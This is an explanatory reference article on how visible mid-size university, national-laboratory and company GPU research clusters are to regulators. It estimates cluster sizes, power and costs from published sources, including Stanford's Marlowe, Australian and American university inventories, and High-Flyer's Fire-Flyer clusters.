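# How visible are university and mid-size research computing clusters to regulators?

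## What is a mid-size research cluster, and what does it mean for a regulator to see it?

A research cluster is a set of networked servers that a university, public laboratory or company research group runs for its own researchers. Scientists use them to simulate climates and proteins, analyse large datasets and, increasingly, train artificial intelligence (AI) models. Much of that work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many simple calculations at once.

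The largest AI clusters belong to companies. In March 2025 the leading one, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025, *Trends in AI Supercomputers*). Research clusters are far smaller, with a few dozen to a few thousand chips, and no authority or public list covers them all. They matter to AI policymakers because a cluster's size limits what anyone can train on it, and because some laws and proposals impose duties on computing above a stated size. How many of them a regulator can see depends on what counts as one cluster and what counts as seeing it.

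### The machine and its owners

Stanford University's Marlowe is a convenient example because the university publishes so much about it. *About Marlowe*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), lists 31 servers with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs each, for a total of 248. According to Nvidia's specification, each server is about 36 cm high and 90 cm deep, weighs up to 130 kg, and has two conventional processors alongside the GPUs. Together, the servers weigh about four tonnes.

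The network connects these servers into a cluster. A large training run uses many chips that must keep exchanging intermediate results, so slow links would leave them idle. Marlowe's servers exchange data at 400 gigabits per second and share 5.5 petabytes of storage. Researchers normally submit jobs to a scheduler, often Slurm. Wichita State University's *BeoShock HPC Buy-In Program* explains that the scheduler decides who gets which machines and when each job starts and stops. The operator of a shared cluster can therefore usually tell who used how many chips, and for how long.

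Marlowe is a central campus cluster run by university staff, and faculty from all seven schools can apply for time on it. Many universities also have a "condominium" arrangement, in which individual laboratories buy servers (nodes) and add them to a shared machine, so one cluster can have many owners on paper. The San Diego Supercomputer Center's *TSCC Condo* describes researchers who buy nodes with equipment money from their grants and may then keep them to themselves or borrow idle ones from colleagues. Under the University of Southern California's *Condo Cluster Program Purchase Request Model*, the research group buys the nodes, cables and warranty, while the university pays for racks, switches, power and cooling.

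Several institutions may also share a regional or national centre. Ten use the Empire AI Alpha cluster, and *The Empire AI Alpha Fairshare and Performance Model* (Arias) describes a scheduler that puts fairness between institutions ahead of first come, first served. Equipment can also change owners. According to the Ohio Supercomputer Center's *Revamped Ascend cluster supports AI, medical research, and education* (2025), Ohio State University's medical centre and college of medicine made the expansion of that statewide cluster possible by transferring ownership of research computing equipment to the Center. A register that listed either as the equipment's owner would then have been out of date.

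It is not obvious where one cluster stops and the next begins. Stanford, for example, also runs Sherlock, an older shared cluster with over 1,000 GPUs. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025), which accompanies the main public dataset, defines a cluster as chips on a continuous campus without significant physical separation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, counts chips together if they are in the same place, if the links between servers exceed 25 gigabits per second, or if their owner has networked them to work jointly. One of its examples is three eight-GPU H100 servers in the same building. Read literally, this definition would include three unconnected servers in laboratories on different floors, although nobody on the campus would call them a cluster.

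### Measuring size

FLOP and FLOP/s are easily confused. FLOP counts the arithmetic operations a computation uses, and FLOP/s is the rate at which hardware performs them, just as kilometres measure distance and kilometres per hour measure speed. An H100 running at its full rated speed for a day would perform about 8.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, though real programs run slower than that.

The rating depends on numerical precision, the number of bits the machine uses for each number. Pilz and colleagues compare it to writing a sum of money to the last cent or rounding it to the nearest billion. Simulation often needs 64 bits. AI training moved from 32 bits to 16 in the late 2010s and has begun to move to 8. Chips work much faster at low precision, so a speed means little unless the precision is given. Stanford's *Welcome to Marlowe* gives the cluster's speed as 11.1 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion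 operations per second). At 16-bit precision, the cluster's 248 H100s are rated at about 245 petaflops in total, some 22 times as much. The lower figure almost certainly refers to 64-bit work.

A threshold based on computing speed can fail if it doesn't specify numerical precision. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes any installation with at least 100 trillion operations per second or at least 100 GPUs, but doesn't say at what precision the speed is measured. At 16 bits, about a tenth of a single H100 would qualify.

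The H100-equivalent avoids some of these problems by measuring capacity against one well-known chip, the H100, which can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. (NVIDIA's datasheet lists 1,979 trillion, but a footnote halves that for calculations that cannot use "sparsity", a shortcut for data with many zeros.) Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses 8-bit operations instead, but this rarely changes the ratio between two chips, because speed tends to double each time the number of bits halves. On that measure, one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. A count of GPUs is a poor substitute because it treats different models as equal. BYU, for instance, lists 367 GPUs in its research computing office, but that total includes several models, among them a single small T4 in each login server.

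"Mid-size" has no official definition. This reference uses a range of roughly 16 to 5,000 H100-equivalents, divided at 100 and 1,000. These boundaries are our convention, although others have drawn lines at or near some of them. The draft agreement would require monitoring above 16, Shu and colleagues use 100 GPUs, and Epoch AI's dataset includes clusters built after 2024 only if they have at least 1,000 H100-equivalents. The upper limit of 5,000 is about where the best-equipped campus now stands, judging by UT Austin's *UT Eclipses 5,000 GPUs To Increase Dominance in Open-Source AI*, though that figure covers GPUs of any kind. Even 5,000 H100-equivalents would be less than 1/3,000 of the world total, which had passed 15 million by the time of Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

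A small cluster can be within the lowest boundary on speed but over it on memory. The University of Arizona's *HPC Buy-In Opportunity* (2026) describes a new campus cluster with two eight-GPU servers of H200s, a later version of the H100 with similar speed and more memory. Their combined speed is 16 H100-equivalents, which does not exceed the draft agreement's limit. But the draft agreement also sets a limit of 1,280 gigabytes of total GPU memory, and the sixteen H200s have about 2,256, even before any researcher buys a node to add to the cluster.

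### From chips to power and money

Epoch AI estimates a cluster's peak power demand by multiplying the chips' rated power by two overheads, one for the rest of the computing equipment and one for the building. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Eight of them draw 5.6 kW, while the complete Nvidia server draws up to 10.2 kW, and the ratio of the two is 1.82. The building overhead, which covers cooling and electrical losses, averaged about 1.14 in specialised American AI data centres in 2023. For each H100, then:

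- computing equipment: 700 W × 1.82 ≈ 1.27 kW
- with the building: 1.27 kW × 1.14 ≈ 1.45 kW

Marlowe would need about 360 kW at full load by this estimate, which is probably low for a university. The average building overhead across American data centres was 1.43, and an older campus machine room may well be closer to that, which would bring the total to about 1.8 kW per chip. The 10.2 kW covers only one server, so it leaves out shared storage and the switches between servers. Pilz and colleagues used a factor of 2.03 where Epoch AI's documentation has 1.82, which gives 1.62 kW per chip.

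Hardware cost works the same way but rests on weaker numbers, since Nvidia publishes no list prices for these chips. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) puts the average price of an H100 or H200 in 2025 at $22,000 to $30,000, with a midpoint of about $25,600. Epoch AI multiplies the chip price by 1.64 for the rest of the server, by 1.23 for the network between servers, and by 0.85 for the discount that large buyers negotiate. The result is about $43,900 per H100, or $10.9 million for a machine of Marlowe's size, excluding the building, electricity and staff.

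This figure may be too low because the $25,600 chip price is an average over Nvidia's sales, much of which go to very large customers, so it may already reflect the 15% discount. A laboratory that wants two servers will also get little of that discount, if any. *NVIDIA H100 Price 2026* (2025), a guide by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, updated in October 2026, still lists single H100s at $27,000 to $40,000. But the figure may also be too high, because the server factor of 1.64 comes from three older chips. You and colleagues found public listings of complete H100 servers at about $35,000 per GPU, only 1.37 times their chip price. Pilz and colleagues consider estimates of this type accurate to within a factor of about three, and claiming more precision here would be unwise.

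| H100-equivalents | Peak power, building included | Hardware cost (central estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 23 kW | $0.7 million |
| 100 | 145 kW | $4.4 million |
| 1,000 | 1.45 MW | $44 million |
| 5,000 | 7.3 MW | $220 million |

The table assumes that every chip is an H100. Newer chips deliver more computing per watt, so a cluster of the same capacity may draw less power.

### Four kinds of visibility

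When someone asks whether a cluster is "visible", they may have any of four observers in mind.

A cluster is visible to the public if an outsider can learn from open sources that it exists and how large it is. The owner mostly decides whether to disclose this. Universities have good reasons to advertise their machines, such as recruiting staff and students, but they can stop at any time.

A funder sees what its own money bought, which in a condominium cluster may be a single node. Each agency has a record of the purchase its own grant paid for, and none of them learns the size of the whole cluster. A funder can also know about equipment that the public doesn't, such as a server in a departmental basement that no web page mentions.

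A cluster is visible to a regulator if the regulator holds, or can lawfully demand, a record of the cluster's owner, location and chips. The record is limited by what the person supplying the information knows. A central computing office can list the machines in its own data centre but may not know what individual departments have bought.

An inspector can go into the machine room and compare the record with the racks. The draft agreement requires this on the grounds that some owners would refuse to declare their chips voluntarily, that the United States and China would each suspect the other of hiding some, and that remote technical checks are immature and easy to dodge, for instance by never updating a chip's firmware. These arguments concern rival states and a ban on dangerous AI, so a regulator who only wants an inventory of domestic campuses could probably accept weaker checks. A count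 of chips also doesn't reveal what they are computing, which the draft agreement treats as a separate verification problem.

Marlowe does very well by the public standard, because anyone can look up its chip model, its network and the names of the people who run it. Stanford HAI (2026) announced in advance that a team led by the computer scientist Jure Leskovec would use 192 of Marlowe's GPUs for a week in September to train a model of the living cell. But public information goes out of date, and Stanford's documentation still places Marlowe among the world's hundred most powerful clusters. The hundredth machine on the 2026 Top500, a ranking of supercomputers that owners choose to submit, however, runs at 21.85 petaflops, about twice Marlowe's stated speed.

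This openness doesn't give regulators a record of the cluster or the power to demand one. A regulator that did open a file on Marlowe would have to decide whether to list it under Stanford, which owns it, or under SLAC, the national laboratory that houses it and that Stanford operates for the US Department of Energy. An inspector would have almost no verified information to start from, because the figure of 248 GPUs comes from the owner and the vendor, not from an independent count. Marlowe is also only the part of Stanford's computing that the university publicizes. NVIDIA's *Stanford's DGX SuperPOD Marlowe Helps Researchers Scale AI and Data-Driven Discovery* briefly mentions "specialized departmental clusters" at the university without giving their number or sizes, so an outsider could know everything about Marlowe and still badly misjudge how much computing Stanford has.

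## How many GPUs do universities hold?

No country appears to have a full count of its university GPUs. Partial counts exist, the best of them from Australia, but most were made for other purposes, and they differ so much in what they include that adding them together takes some care.

### Australia's count

Eight Australian universities and CSIRO, the national science agency, held a total of 2,241 GPUs as of October 2024, according to *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (Kitaeff, Betbeder-Matibet and colleagues, 2025). Research computing staff at each institution filled in the same template for a session at a 2024 conference, eResearch Australasia. The template covered the number and models of GPUs, as well as processors, storage, staff, funding and users. Replacing the whole infrastructure, including the GPUs, would cost about AUD 144 million.

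| Institution | GPUs | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Monash | 490 | H100, A100, V100 and four smaller models |
| CSIRO | 444 | H100 |
| Melbourne | 408 | 80% A100, 15% H100, 5% V100 |
| Swinburne | 300 | A100, V100, P100 |
| Adelaide | 200 | A100 |
| UNSW | 117 | H200, A100, V100, L40S |
| Queensland | 114 | H100, A100, AMD models and others |
| Sydney | 108 | V100 |
| Western Australia | 38 | A100, V100, P100, AMD MI210 |

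These figures add up to 2,219, which is 22 fewer than the headline total. The paper also gives the number of institutions as eight in some places and nine in others. At one point it mentions 96,400 processor cores at eight institutions, which is exactly the total without Swinburne, so Swinburne's figures probably arrived late and the authors revised only part of the text. The 1% discrepancy hardly matters here, but it shows that even a small, cooperative survey can produce inconsistent totals.

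The mix of models matters far more. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second and the older V100 at 125 trillion, or about 0.32 and 0.13 H100-equivalents. CSIRO, Melbourne, Adelaide and Sydney gave enough detail for a conversion. Their 1,160 GPUs come to about 690 H100-equivalents, including 444 at CSIRO and 14 from Sydney's 108 GPUs. The other five institutions listed their models but not how many they had of each. If their GPUs average between a V100 and an A100, the nine institutions together held roughly 800 to 1,000 H100-equivalents, which a single large American campus cluster can now nearly match.

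Most of Australia's roughly forty universities took no part. The template went to central facilities, so it would have missed servers that laboratories run for themselves, and the authors deliberately left out cloud computing. They state that these institutions have 43% of national GPU resources, but the comparison is only with the roughly 3,000 GPUs at Australia's two national centres.

### American universities

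The United States has more university computing, but the figures for it are worse. Shu and colleagues examined about 50 leading universities, using the 100-teraflop or 100-GPU rule described above, but they don't tabulate GPUs by university. Many of their entries are speeds in petaflops, and their sources are mostly web pages of very different ages. The figures for two of the best-known machines come from the June 2023 Top500, and those for a third such machine date from 2019.

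The survey's results also conflict on which university machine is fastest. One passage lists Purdue's Gautschi, at 10.7 petaflops, while others list the University of Florida's HiPerGator AI, at 17.2, or Frontera, at the University of Texas at Austin, at 23.5. Some of the conflict may arise because the survey groups centres funded by the National Science Foundation (NSF) with the national laboratories, but lists Frontera, which the NSF funded, as a university machine. Shu and colleagues also credit a data centre shared by several Massachusetts universities with "tens of thousands of modern GPU devices". This is hard to believe, because Harvard's most powerful cluster is in that building and has 1,144 GPUs. The survey is useful on how campuses organise and pay for computing, but nobody could derive a national total from it.

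Universities' own announcements are more specific, at least about their newest machines.

| University | System | GPUs | Approximate H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| UT Austin | Horizon | 4,000 Blackwell | 10,000 |
| Harvard | Kempner AI cluster | 1,144, mixed | 900 |
| Illinois | Delta and DeltaAI | 1,048, mixed | 750 |
| Texas A&M | VISION | 760 H200 | 760 |
| Florida | HiPerGator | 504 B200 | 1,150 |
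| Stanford | Marlowe | 248 H100 | 248 |

Horizon is the largest by a wide margin, and its history shows that announced totals can include GPUs that are not yet installed. In 2025 UT Austin announced that it had "amassed" more than 5,000 advanced GPUs, but more than 4,000 of them were Horizon's and had not yet been installed. In spring 2026, *An Update on the NSF Leadership Class Computing Facility* (Stanzione, 2026), a slide deck by the director of the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC), put the centre's total at about 1,000 GPUs and reported that about 1,500 of Horizon's were on site. In July, TACC's *Opening The Future of Science* (2026) reported that all 4,000 were operational. They are in a commercial data centre in Round Rock, away from the main campus.

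Stanzione's slides list Horizon's capacity as about 20 exaflops at 16 bits (an exaflop is a thousand petaflops), or 5 petaflops per GPU. That matches Nvidia's rating with the sparsity shortcut, so the figure comparable with an H100's 990 trillion operations per second is half as large, 2.5 petaflops per GPU. Horizon is therefore equivalent to about 10,000 H100s, twice the upper limit of the mid-size range used here, so the best-equipped American university is already above that range when measured by capacity instead of number of GPUs.

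*Massive Increase of Computing Power for Kempner Institute at Harvard* (John, 2026) lists the institute's GPUs as 144 A100s, 384 H100s, 424 H200s and 192 RTX PRO 6000s. Universities rarely publish this much detail. The stated speed of 1.79 exaflops is nearly double what these chips' dense 16-bit ratings allow, so it presumably assumes sparsity or lower precision. The expansion more than doubled the cluster from 528 GPUs, which shows how quickly a count can go out of date. The count also leaves out Cannon, Harvard's separate campus-wide cluster.

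Texas A&M University System's *Texas A&M System Home to Nation's Fastest University Supercomputer* gives VISION's cost as well as its size. The $45 million investment comes to about $59,000 per GPU, a third more than the previous section's estimate of $43,900. Storage, which that estimate left out, probably accounts for part of the gap.

The Florida figure comes from the University of Florida (2025) and covers only the newest part of HiPerGator. Shu and colleagues list 1,120 older A100s at the same university, but it isn't clear how many are still in service. The Illinois figures come from the State of AI Report's *Compute Index Sources*, an index of GPU clusters.

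Announcements of this kind are nearly useless for ranking. Texas A&M calls VISION the most powerful university supercomputer in the country, while UT Austin says it has the most AI computing power in academia. Digital Watch's *Lincoln Lab launches most powerful AI supercomputer at US university* describes a machine with just over 600 GPUs at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Texas Tech University (2026) says that its purchase of Nvidia's B300 generation has "leapfrogged all other institutions". Each claim may have been defensible on some measure when it was made, since a 64-bit benchmark, a count of GPUs and an AI speed rating can easily put different machines first.

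### Other countries

Britain's best-documented university machine is Isambard-AI at Bristol. The State of AI Report lists it as having 5,448 GH200s, each containing one H100-class GPU. It is a national facility on a university site, so we can infer almost nothing from its size about what other British universities own. The report also lists 2,800 GH200s at KAUST in Saudi Arabia, more GPUs than Kitaeff and colleagues counted at nine Australian institutions.

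Japan's education ministry (MEXT) sent a questionnaire about shared computing for science to 933 universities, colleges and research bodies in May 2026, and 536 had replied by late June, according to its *「AI for Scienceを支える共用計算資源に関する整備計画等のアンケート調査」について* (2026). The ministry asked about their plans because the government aims to increase shared computing for AI in science at least tenfold by fiscal 2030. The questions concerned shared equipment, so even a full response would have left out most of what laboratories own privately.

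The evidence from South Korea is more anecdotal. The Asia Business Daily's *KAIST Has Only Two H100 Servers for National Projects* described one of the country's leading technical universities in early 2025 and quoted a researcher who said most university GPUs were low-end models. In Germany, *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026) found 87 clusters at 63 of 102 institutions, but measured their size in processor cores rather than GPUs. Canada, India and China seem to have no published inventory like the Australian one.

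### Why a university may not know its own total

Stanford's figures suggest that a university can have many GPUs outside its best-known clusters. NVIDIA says Stanford's computing systems together deliver more than 18 million GPU-hours a year, which would take at least 2,050 GPUs running nonstop (8,760 hours each). Marlowe and the older Sherlock cluster have about 1,250 between them. Sherlock's published figure of "over 1,000" is imprecise, and some of the hours may come from rented machines, but a gap of 800 GPUs is too large to be explained by rounding.

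Laboratory ownership is the most familiar cause. Shu and colleagues report that about 70% of R1 universities, the American category for those with the most research, run condominium programmes. Nodes that laboratories buy through these programmes are fairly easy to count, since the central scheduler has to list them. A laboratory's own server, or a workstation with two good GPUs under someone's desk, does not appear in the scheduler's records. The university's finance office may have an invoice for it, but might not have one for a donated GPU.

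Invoices help in counting GPUs only if the accounts identify what was bought. *'Precious' GPU, Poorly Managed at Research Institutes*, from The Asia Business Daily, reports that auditors of South Korea's public research institutes found expensive GPUs booked as consumables instead of assets. An employee at one institute had been mining cryptocurrency on a server with the institute's GPUs. These were government institutes, not universities, but any organisation whose researchers buy parts on project budgets could make the same bookkeeping mistake. A search of its asset register would then miss those GPUs, even if everyone involved answered honestly.

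Counting GPUs with software doesn't always work either. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) describes an academic cluster with 880 GPUs from four generations. The study excluded some of them from its data because the monitoring tools were unreliable on certain models. The installed total was known from other records, but an administrator who relied on the monitoring data alone would have undercounted. The University of Chicago Data Science Institute's *DSI Cluster Impact* has a page that is meant to calculate the number of installed GPUs from scheduler records every night. In July 2026 the page listed five GPU models but showed "not yet" in place of the number.

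Sharing between institutions also makes GPUs hard to count, because the same GPU can appear in several totals or in none. Harrison (2025), in *Alpha + Beta hardware (fall 2025)*, describes the H100 and GB200 systems of Empire AI, a centre shared by ten institutions. Each institution could reasonably list these GPUs among its resources, and if all ten did, a sum of their lists would count the GPUs ten times. Members of the National Research Platform instead keep their own servers and open them to researchers elsewhere, as Government Technology explains, so a list of the platform's GPUs would overlap with the campuses' own lists.

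Rented capacity fits none of these categories. In July 2026 a South Korean government programme worth about 15.3 billion won began giving universities and public institutes remote access to H100s and newer B300s, according to Money Today (2026). Samsung SDS and other companies provide the GPUs until March 2027. A university in the programme may own no GPU better than a gaming card and still train on a modern cluster for eight months. The Australian and American surveys both exclude this kind of access. That is correct for a count of holdings, but holdings are a poorer guide to what a university can do when it also has rented GPUs.

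### What a single researcher can use

*Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers in which a typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Researchers usually know what they have access to, so these figures are good evidence of scarcity. However, they cannot be scaled up to estimate how many GPUs universities hold, because many people's answers include the same GPU.

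Multiplying the number of users by four GPUs each would greatly overestimate how many GPUs the nine Australian institutions had. They had about 6,080 active users, so the estimate would be more than 24,000 GPUs, eleven times the actual number. They had roughly one GPU for every three users, which works because most users aren't running anything most of the time.

How much computing one person can use also depends on local rules. At Florida, according to Shu and colleagues, a group can buy five years of priority on one GPU for $1,200 and can use idle hardware up to nine times what it has bought. One project at the Kempner Institute can reserve nearly 400 H200s. TACC stops every job after 48 hours, however many servers it uses. A researcher who reports access to four GPUs could therefore work at a university with eight GPUs or at one with 5,000.

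### An estimate for the United States

A rough American total is possible if every assumption is stated. The estimate starts with published counts from universities or the State of AI Report: about 5,000 GPUs at UT Austin, 1,250 at Stanford, 1,144 at Harvard, 1,048 at Illinois, 760 at Texas A&M and 504 at Florida. The total for these six universities is about 9,700, including machines that the NSF funds for researchers nationwide. Excluding UT Austin's Horizon as a national facility would lower the total by 4,000.

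Everything after this is inference. Allen and Taufer analysed 146 R1 universities, which leaves 140 without a figure here. The estimates assume that each of these resembles one of the eight Australian universities, excluding CSIRO. The low case assigns each the smallest Australian holding of GPUs, the middle case the average, and the high case the largest. The high case also adds 65% for machines outside central clusters, the gap that Stanford's GPU-hours imply.

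| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published, six universities | 9,700 | 9,700 | 9,700 |
| Assumed GPUs at each of 140 others | 38 | 222 | 490 |
| Inferred, central clusters | 5,300 | 31,100 | 68,600 |
| Inferred, other machines | 0 | 0 | 44,600 |
| Total GPUs | 15,000 | 41,000 | 123,000 |

The high case of 490 GPUs per campus is an upper bound, and the true average is probably lower. At the earlier estimate of $43,900 per H100, 490 H100s would cost $21.5 million. Allen and Taufer put median annual spending on computing research at $6.1 million for R1 universities in states that qualify for a federal programme for places with less research funding, and at $14.9 million for those in other states. Older GPUs are cheaper and universities spread their purchases over several years, so a typical campus could still have 490, but the spending figures make that unlikely as an average.

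The middle case could be too high or too low. The Australian participants include most of the country's largest research universities, so their average may be too high for a typical R1 campus. But the data are two years old, and the middle case leaves out laboratory servers. It also covers only 146 R1 universities, while the 2025 edition of the official classification lists 187. Including the other 41 would add about 9,000 GPUs, and smaller universities would add an unknown number more.

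The six universities have at least 14,000 H100-equivalents, including 10,000 from Horizon. If the other 140 have the same mix of models as the Australian universities, their 31,000 GPUs amount to about 8,000 H100-equivalents. Two years of newer purchases could easily have doubled that. Even if every inferred GPU in the high case were as fast as an H100, American research universities would have about 127,000 H100-equivalents, less than 1% of the world's total.

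## How much do national laboratories and companies disclose about their research clusters?

National laboratories usually publish the specifications of machines that outside scientists can apply to use, so that applicants know what they are applying for. They disclose less about clusters reserved for their own staff, and defence agencies may disclose nothing. Companies can choose what to publish, and some publish details to help with recruitment, sales or prestige.

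### National laboratories

The US Department of Energy's Oak Ridge National Laboratory has run two of the best-documented AI supercomputers, Summit and Frontier. Pilz and colleagues list Summit as the world's leading AI system in 2019 and 2020, with a power requirement of 13 MW and a hardware cost of about $200 million. They list Frontier as the leader in 2022 and 2023, with a power requirement of 40 MW and a hardware cost of about $600 million. Most of the reported costs they found came from the public sector.

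Those costs are a poor guide to what a company would pay. Pilz and colleagues cite trade press reports that Summit's GPUs were sold at close to half price and that industrial buyers have historically paid 1.5 to 2 times as much per chip as national laboratories.

Other countries' public research machines vary in how much their announcements reveal:

| System | Country | Announced chips | Approximate H100-equivalents |
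|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier, Oak Ridge | United States | 38,000 | 14,600 |
| Leonardo, CINECA | Italy | 14,000 | 4,400 |
| Summit, Oak Ridge | United States | 27,648 | 3,500 |
| Cloud Brain II, Peng Cheng Laboratory | China | not stated | 1,000 |

The Leonardo figure comes from NVIDIA's *Take the A100 Train*, which announced the machine before CINECA, a consortium of Italian universities, had built it. The conversion assumes each GPU matches a standard A100. Summit, once the largest AI system in the world, would now count as mid-size.

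Estimating the size of Cloud Brain II takes more guesswork. Shenzhen Daily's *Cloud Brain II to start computing test* (2020) named the industrial park that houses it, the floor area (3,011 square metres) and the Huawei processor families inside. It also gave a target speed of 1,000 petaflops, but not the numerical precision. At 64 bits, 1,000 petaflops would have been more than twice the speed of any machine then on the Top500, so the target was almost certainly for 16 bits or fewer. At 16 bits, the target is about 1,000 H100-equivalents.

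In April 2026, the Chinese manufacturer Sugon announced a cluster of 60,000 AI processors in Zhengzhou for scientific research, according to China Daily. The cluster belongs to a national network with more than 200,000 GPUs. Neither number can be converted into H100-equivalents without the chip models, and the network total doesn't show how much computing any one site has. Pilz and colleagues often had this problem with Chinese sources, some of which combine several data centres or count server racks instead of chips.

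Some laboratories that do secret work still disclose their computers. Sierra, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, ran simulations for the US nuclear weapons programme, yet it appeared on the Top500 and its basic design was public. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre, has also publicised its GPU cluster. Intelligence agencies don't routinely publish such details, so public sources offer almost no basis for estimating how much computing power they have.

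Laboratories also buy smaller clusters for their own staff. These can be hard to find even when laboratories publish their details, because they are too small for the best-known datasets. Pilz and colleagues included only systems with at least 1% of the leading system's performance in their dataset, which by March 2025 meant about 2,000 H100-equivalents. A 500-GPU cluster would have been excluded.

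### Public and private shares of known capacity

Companies now own most of the AI computing capacity that researchers can document. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the private share rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the public share, which includes universities, fell from about 60% to about 15%. They classify the rest as mixed, which covers systems with both public and private owners and private projects that got more than a quarter of their funding from a government.

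Total public computing capacity still grew quickly, by a factor of 1.8 a year according to Epoch AI, compared with 2.7 for private capacity. At 1.8 a year, public capacity would grow about 34-fold in six years.

Pilz and colleagues warn that governments tend to be much more transparent about their systems than companies, so the data may understate the shift to private ownership. If the dataset captured public and mixed systems twice as completely as private ones, for example, the true private share would be about 89% instead of 80%. The conclusion that companies own most of the capacity is therefore fairly safe, even though the dataset captures only 10–20% of the total.

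These shares are weak evidence about mid-size research clusters because large cloud and AI companies dominate the private total. One of their data centres can count for more than hundreds of smaller machines.

### Companies outside the cloud and AI industries

Drug makers, car makers, energy companies and trading firms also run research clusters, and some publicise them. The Italian energy company Eni submits its machines to the Top500, and the drug maker Eli Lilly and the car maker Tesla have both announced GPU clusters. These industries' total computing capacity is unclear. Epoch AI reports that about half of Nvidia's revenue from its flagship AI chips in 2023–2025 came from Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle. The other half is a very loose upper limit on these industries' share, because it also includes sales to smaller cloud companies, AI developers such as xAI and buyers in China.

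A company can also disclose a machine without disclosing its own name. TOP500's *AI company J* describes a cluster in Beijing that entered the ranking in November 2020 at number 190 and was still there, at 467, in June 2024. The entry names the manufacturer, Inspur, and the chip models, but it gives no GPU count. The count can be worked out from two other numbers in the entry:

- The Top500 lists 40,800 "cores", and it counts each V100 as 80 of them. A server with two 20-core processors and eight V100s therefore has 680, which gives 60 servers and 480 GPUs.
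- At 64 bits, 480 V100s have a peak speed of 3,744 teraflops and the 120 processors add about 161. The total, 3,905 teraflops, matches the peak speed in the entry.

The cluster was therefore equivalent to about 60 H100s. The missing name matters more to a regulator than the missing count, because the entry identifies nobody the regulator could ask for a record.

Nvidia had a reason to publicize Eos, its in-house cluster, because it sells the same servers to customers. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) gives Eos's planned size as 576 servers and 4,608 H100s, near the top of the mid-size range. The paper is mainly about a Chinese trading firm's cluster.

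### High-Flyer

High-Flyer is a hedge fund that uses computer models to choose its trades. Its co-founder Liang Wenfeng described how its computing grew in *The Madness of High-Flyer* (Yu, 2023), an interview with the Chinese outlet Waves published on 23 May 2023. The firm had 100 GPUs in 2015, 1,000 in 2019 and eventually 10,000. It kept its GPUs in a commercial data centre until it had a few hundred, then built its own machine room. Liang said a few GPUs would have been enough for trading alone, and that most of the investment came from curiosity about what AI could do.

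Fire-Flyer I, High-Flyer's first large cluster, had 1,100 GPUs and cost about 200 million yuan. The Reuters reporter Baptista writes that it began operating in 2020 and used only A100s. The date is plausible, but the chip model is probably wrong, since Yu dates the firm's first A100s to 2021 and the firm's own timeline lists only "accelerator cards". If those cards were V100s, the cluster had less than half the capacity it would have had with A100s.

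The firm retired that machine after 18 months and replaced it with Fire-Flyer II, which cost 1 billion yuan (about $138 million at the exchange rate in Baptista's article). Fire-Flyer II eventually had about 10,000 A100s, or roughly 3,150 H100-equivalents. It was mid-size by the measure used here, although it was one of China's largest company clusters at the time.

High-Flyer was open about its Fire-Flyer II cluster. *High Flyer*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, cites a Chinese press report on the cluster from 29 January 2021. On 26 April 2022, the firm's blog post *开始使用 hfai* (2022) invited outsiders to apply for accounts and train their own models on the cluster. The same year, according to Baptista, the firm's researchers spoke at an Nvidia conference about using the machine efficiently. That December, High-Flyer's *hfai 心法总章* (2022) reported that many researchers and developers had asked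 to try its software.

Even without a published chip count, an outsider could have estimated the size of Fire-Flyer II from the timeline on High-Flyer's website. Fire-Flyer I cost about 182,000 yuan per GPU, and at that price 1 billion yuan would buy 5,500. The timeline also gives 56.74 million GPU-hours for one year of Fire-Flyer II's operation, which would take about 6,500 GPUs running nonstop. Both estimates are too low, the second probably because the firm doubled the cluster's capacity in stages, but they are close enough to show that a trading firm had thousands of GPUs.

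The figure of 10,000 A100s was in print by May 2023, when Yu called High-Flyer a "hidden AI giant". She also cited a report by the Chinese outlet Caijing Eleven that no more than five companies in China had over 10,000 GPUs. High-Flyer may have published the figure earlier. Baptista found it on the company's website and in posts on the messaging service WeChat, but he doesn't date the posts.

High-Flyer announced in spring 2023 that it would develop general-purpose AI, and it named the new organisation DeepSeek. A second Waves interview, from July 2024 and translated by ChinaTalk, described High-Flyer as the only company outside big tech with 10,000 A100s. A month later came the paper by An and colleagues, who worked at DeepSeek, with a nearly complete description of the hardware:

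- About 1,250 servers held eight A100s each, and nearly 200 more servers provided storage.
- Each GPU server drew about 2.5 kW, so together they needed about 3.1 MW before cooling.
- The network had two zones of roughly 600 GPU servers, with only a few links between them.

Even this machine is hard to classify, because its scheduler allowed at most one job at a time to run across both zones. An inspector might reasonably record two clusters of about 1,500 H100-equivalents instead of one. High-Flyer had also designed its own server layout around a cheaper version of the A100 that plugs into a standard slot. An and colleagues estimate that this halved the cost compared with Nvidia's complete servers. Because High-Flyer used its own design, a list of customers for Nvidia's complete servers would have missed the cluster.

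Few people outside Chinese AI and finance seem to have understood the significance of this at the time. Liang recalled that most people could not understand the investment in 2021, and Fortune (2025), citing the Financial Times, reports that acquaintances saw his GPU purchases as a quirky hobby. The Financial Times profiled the firm in June 2024. Wider coverage in English followed in January 2025, when Fire-Flyer II was more than three years old. That month, DeepSeek's models set off a global fall in technology shares, and Baptista went back through High-Flyer's old websites and posts.

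Financial regulators had known the firm for much longer. High-Flyer's timeline lists a Hong Kong asset management licence and approval to bring foreign money into mainland Chinese shares. But these authorisations cover investment management, and there is no reason to think they required a list of GPUs. Fire-Flyer II was therefore public knowledge, at least among readers of Chinese, but there is no known regulatory record of its chips.

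### Why owners stay silent

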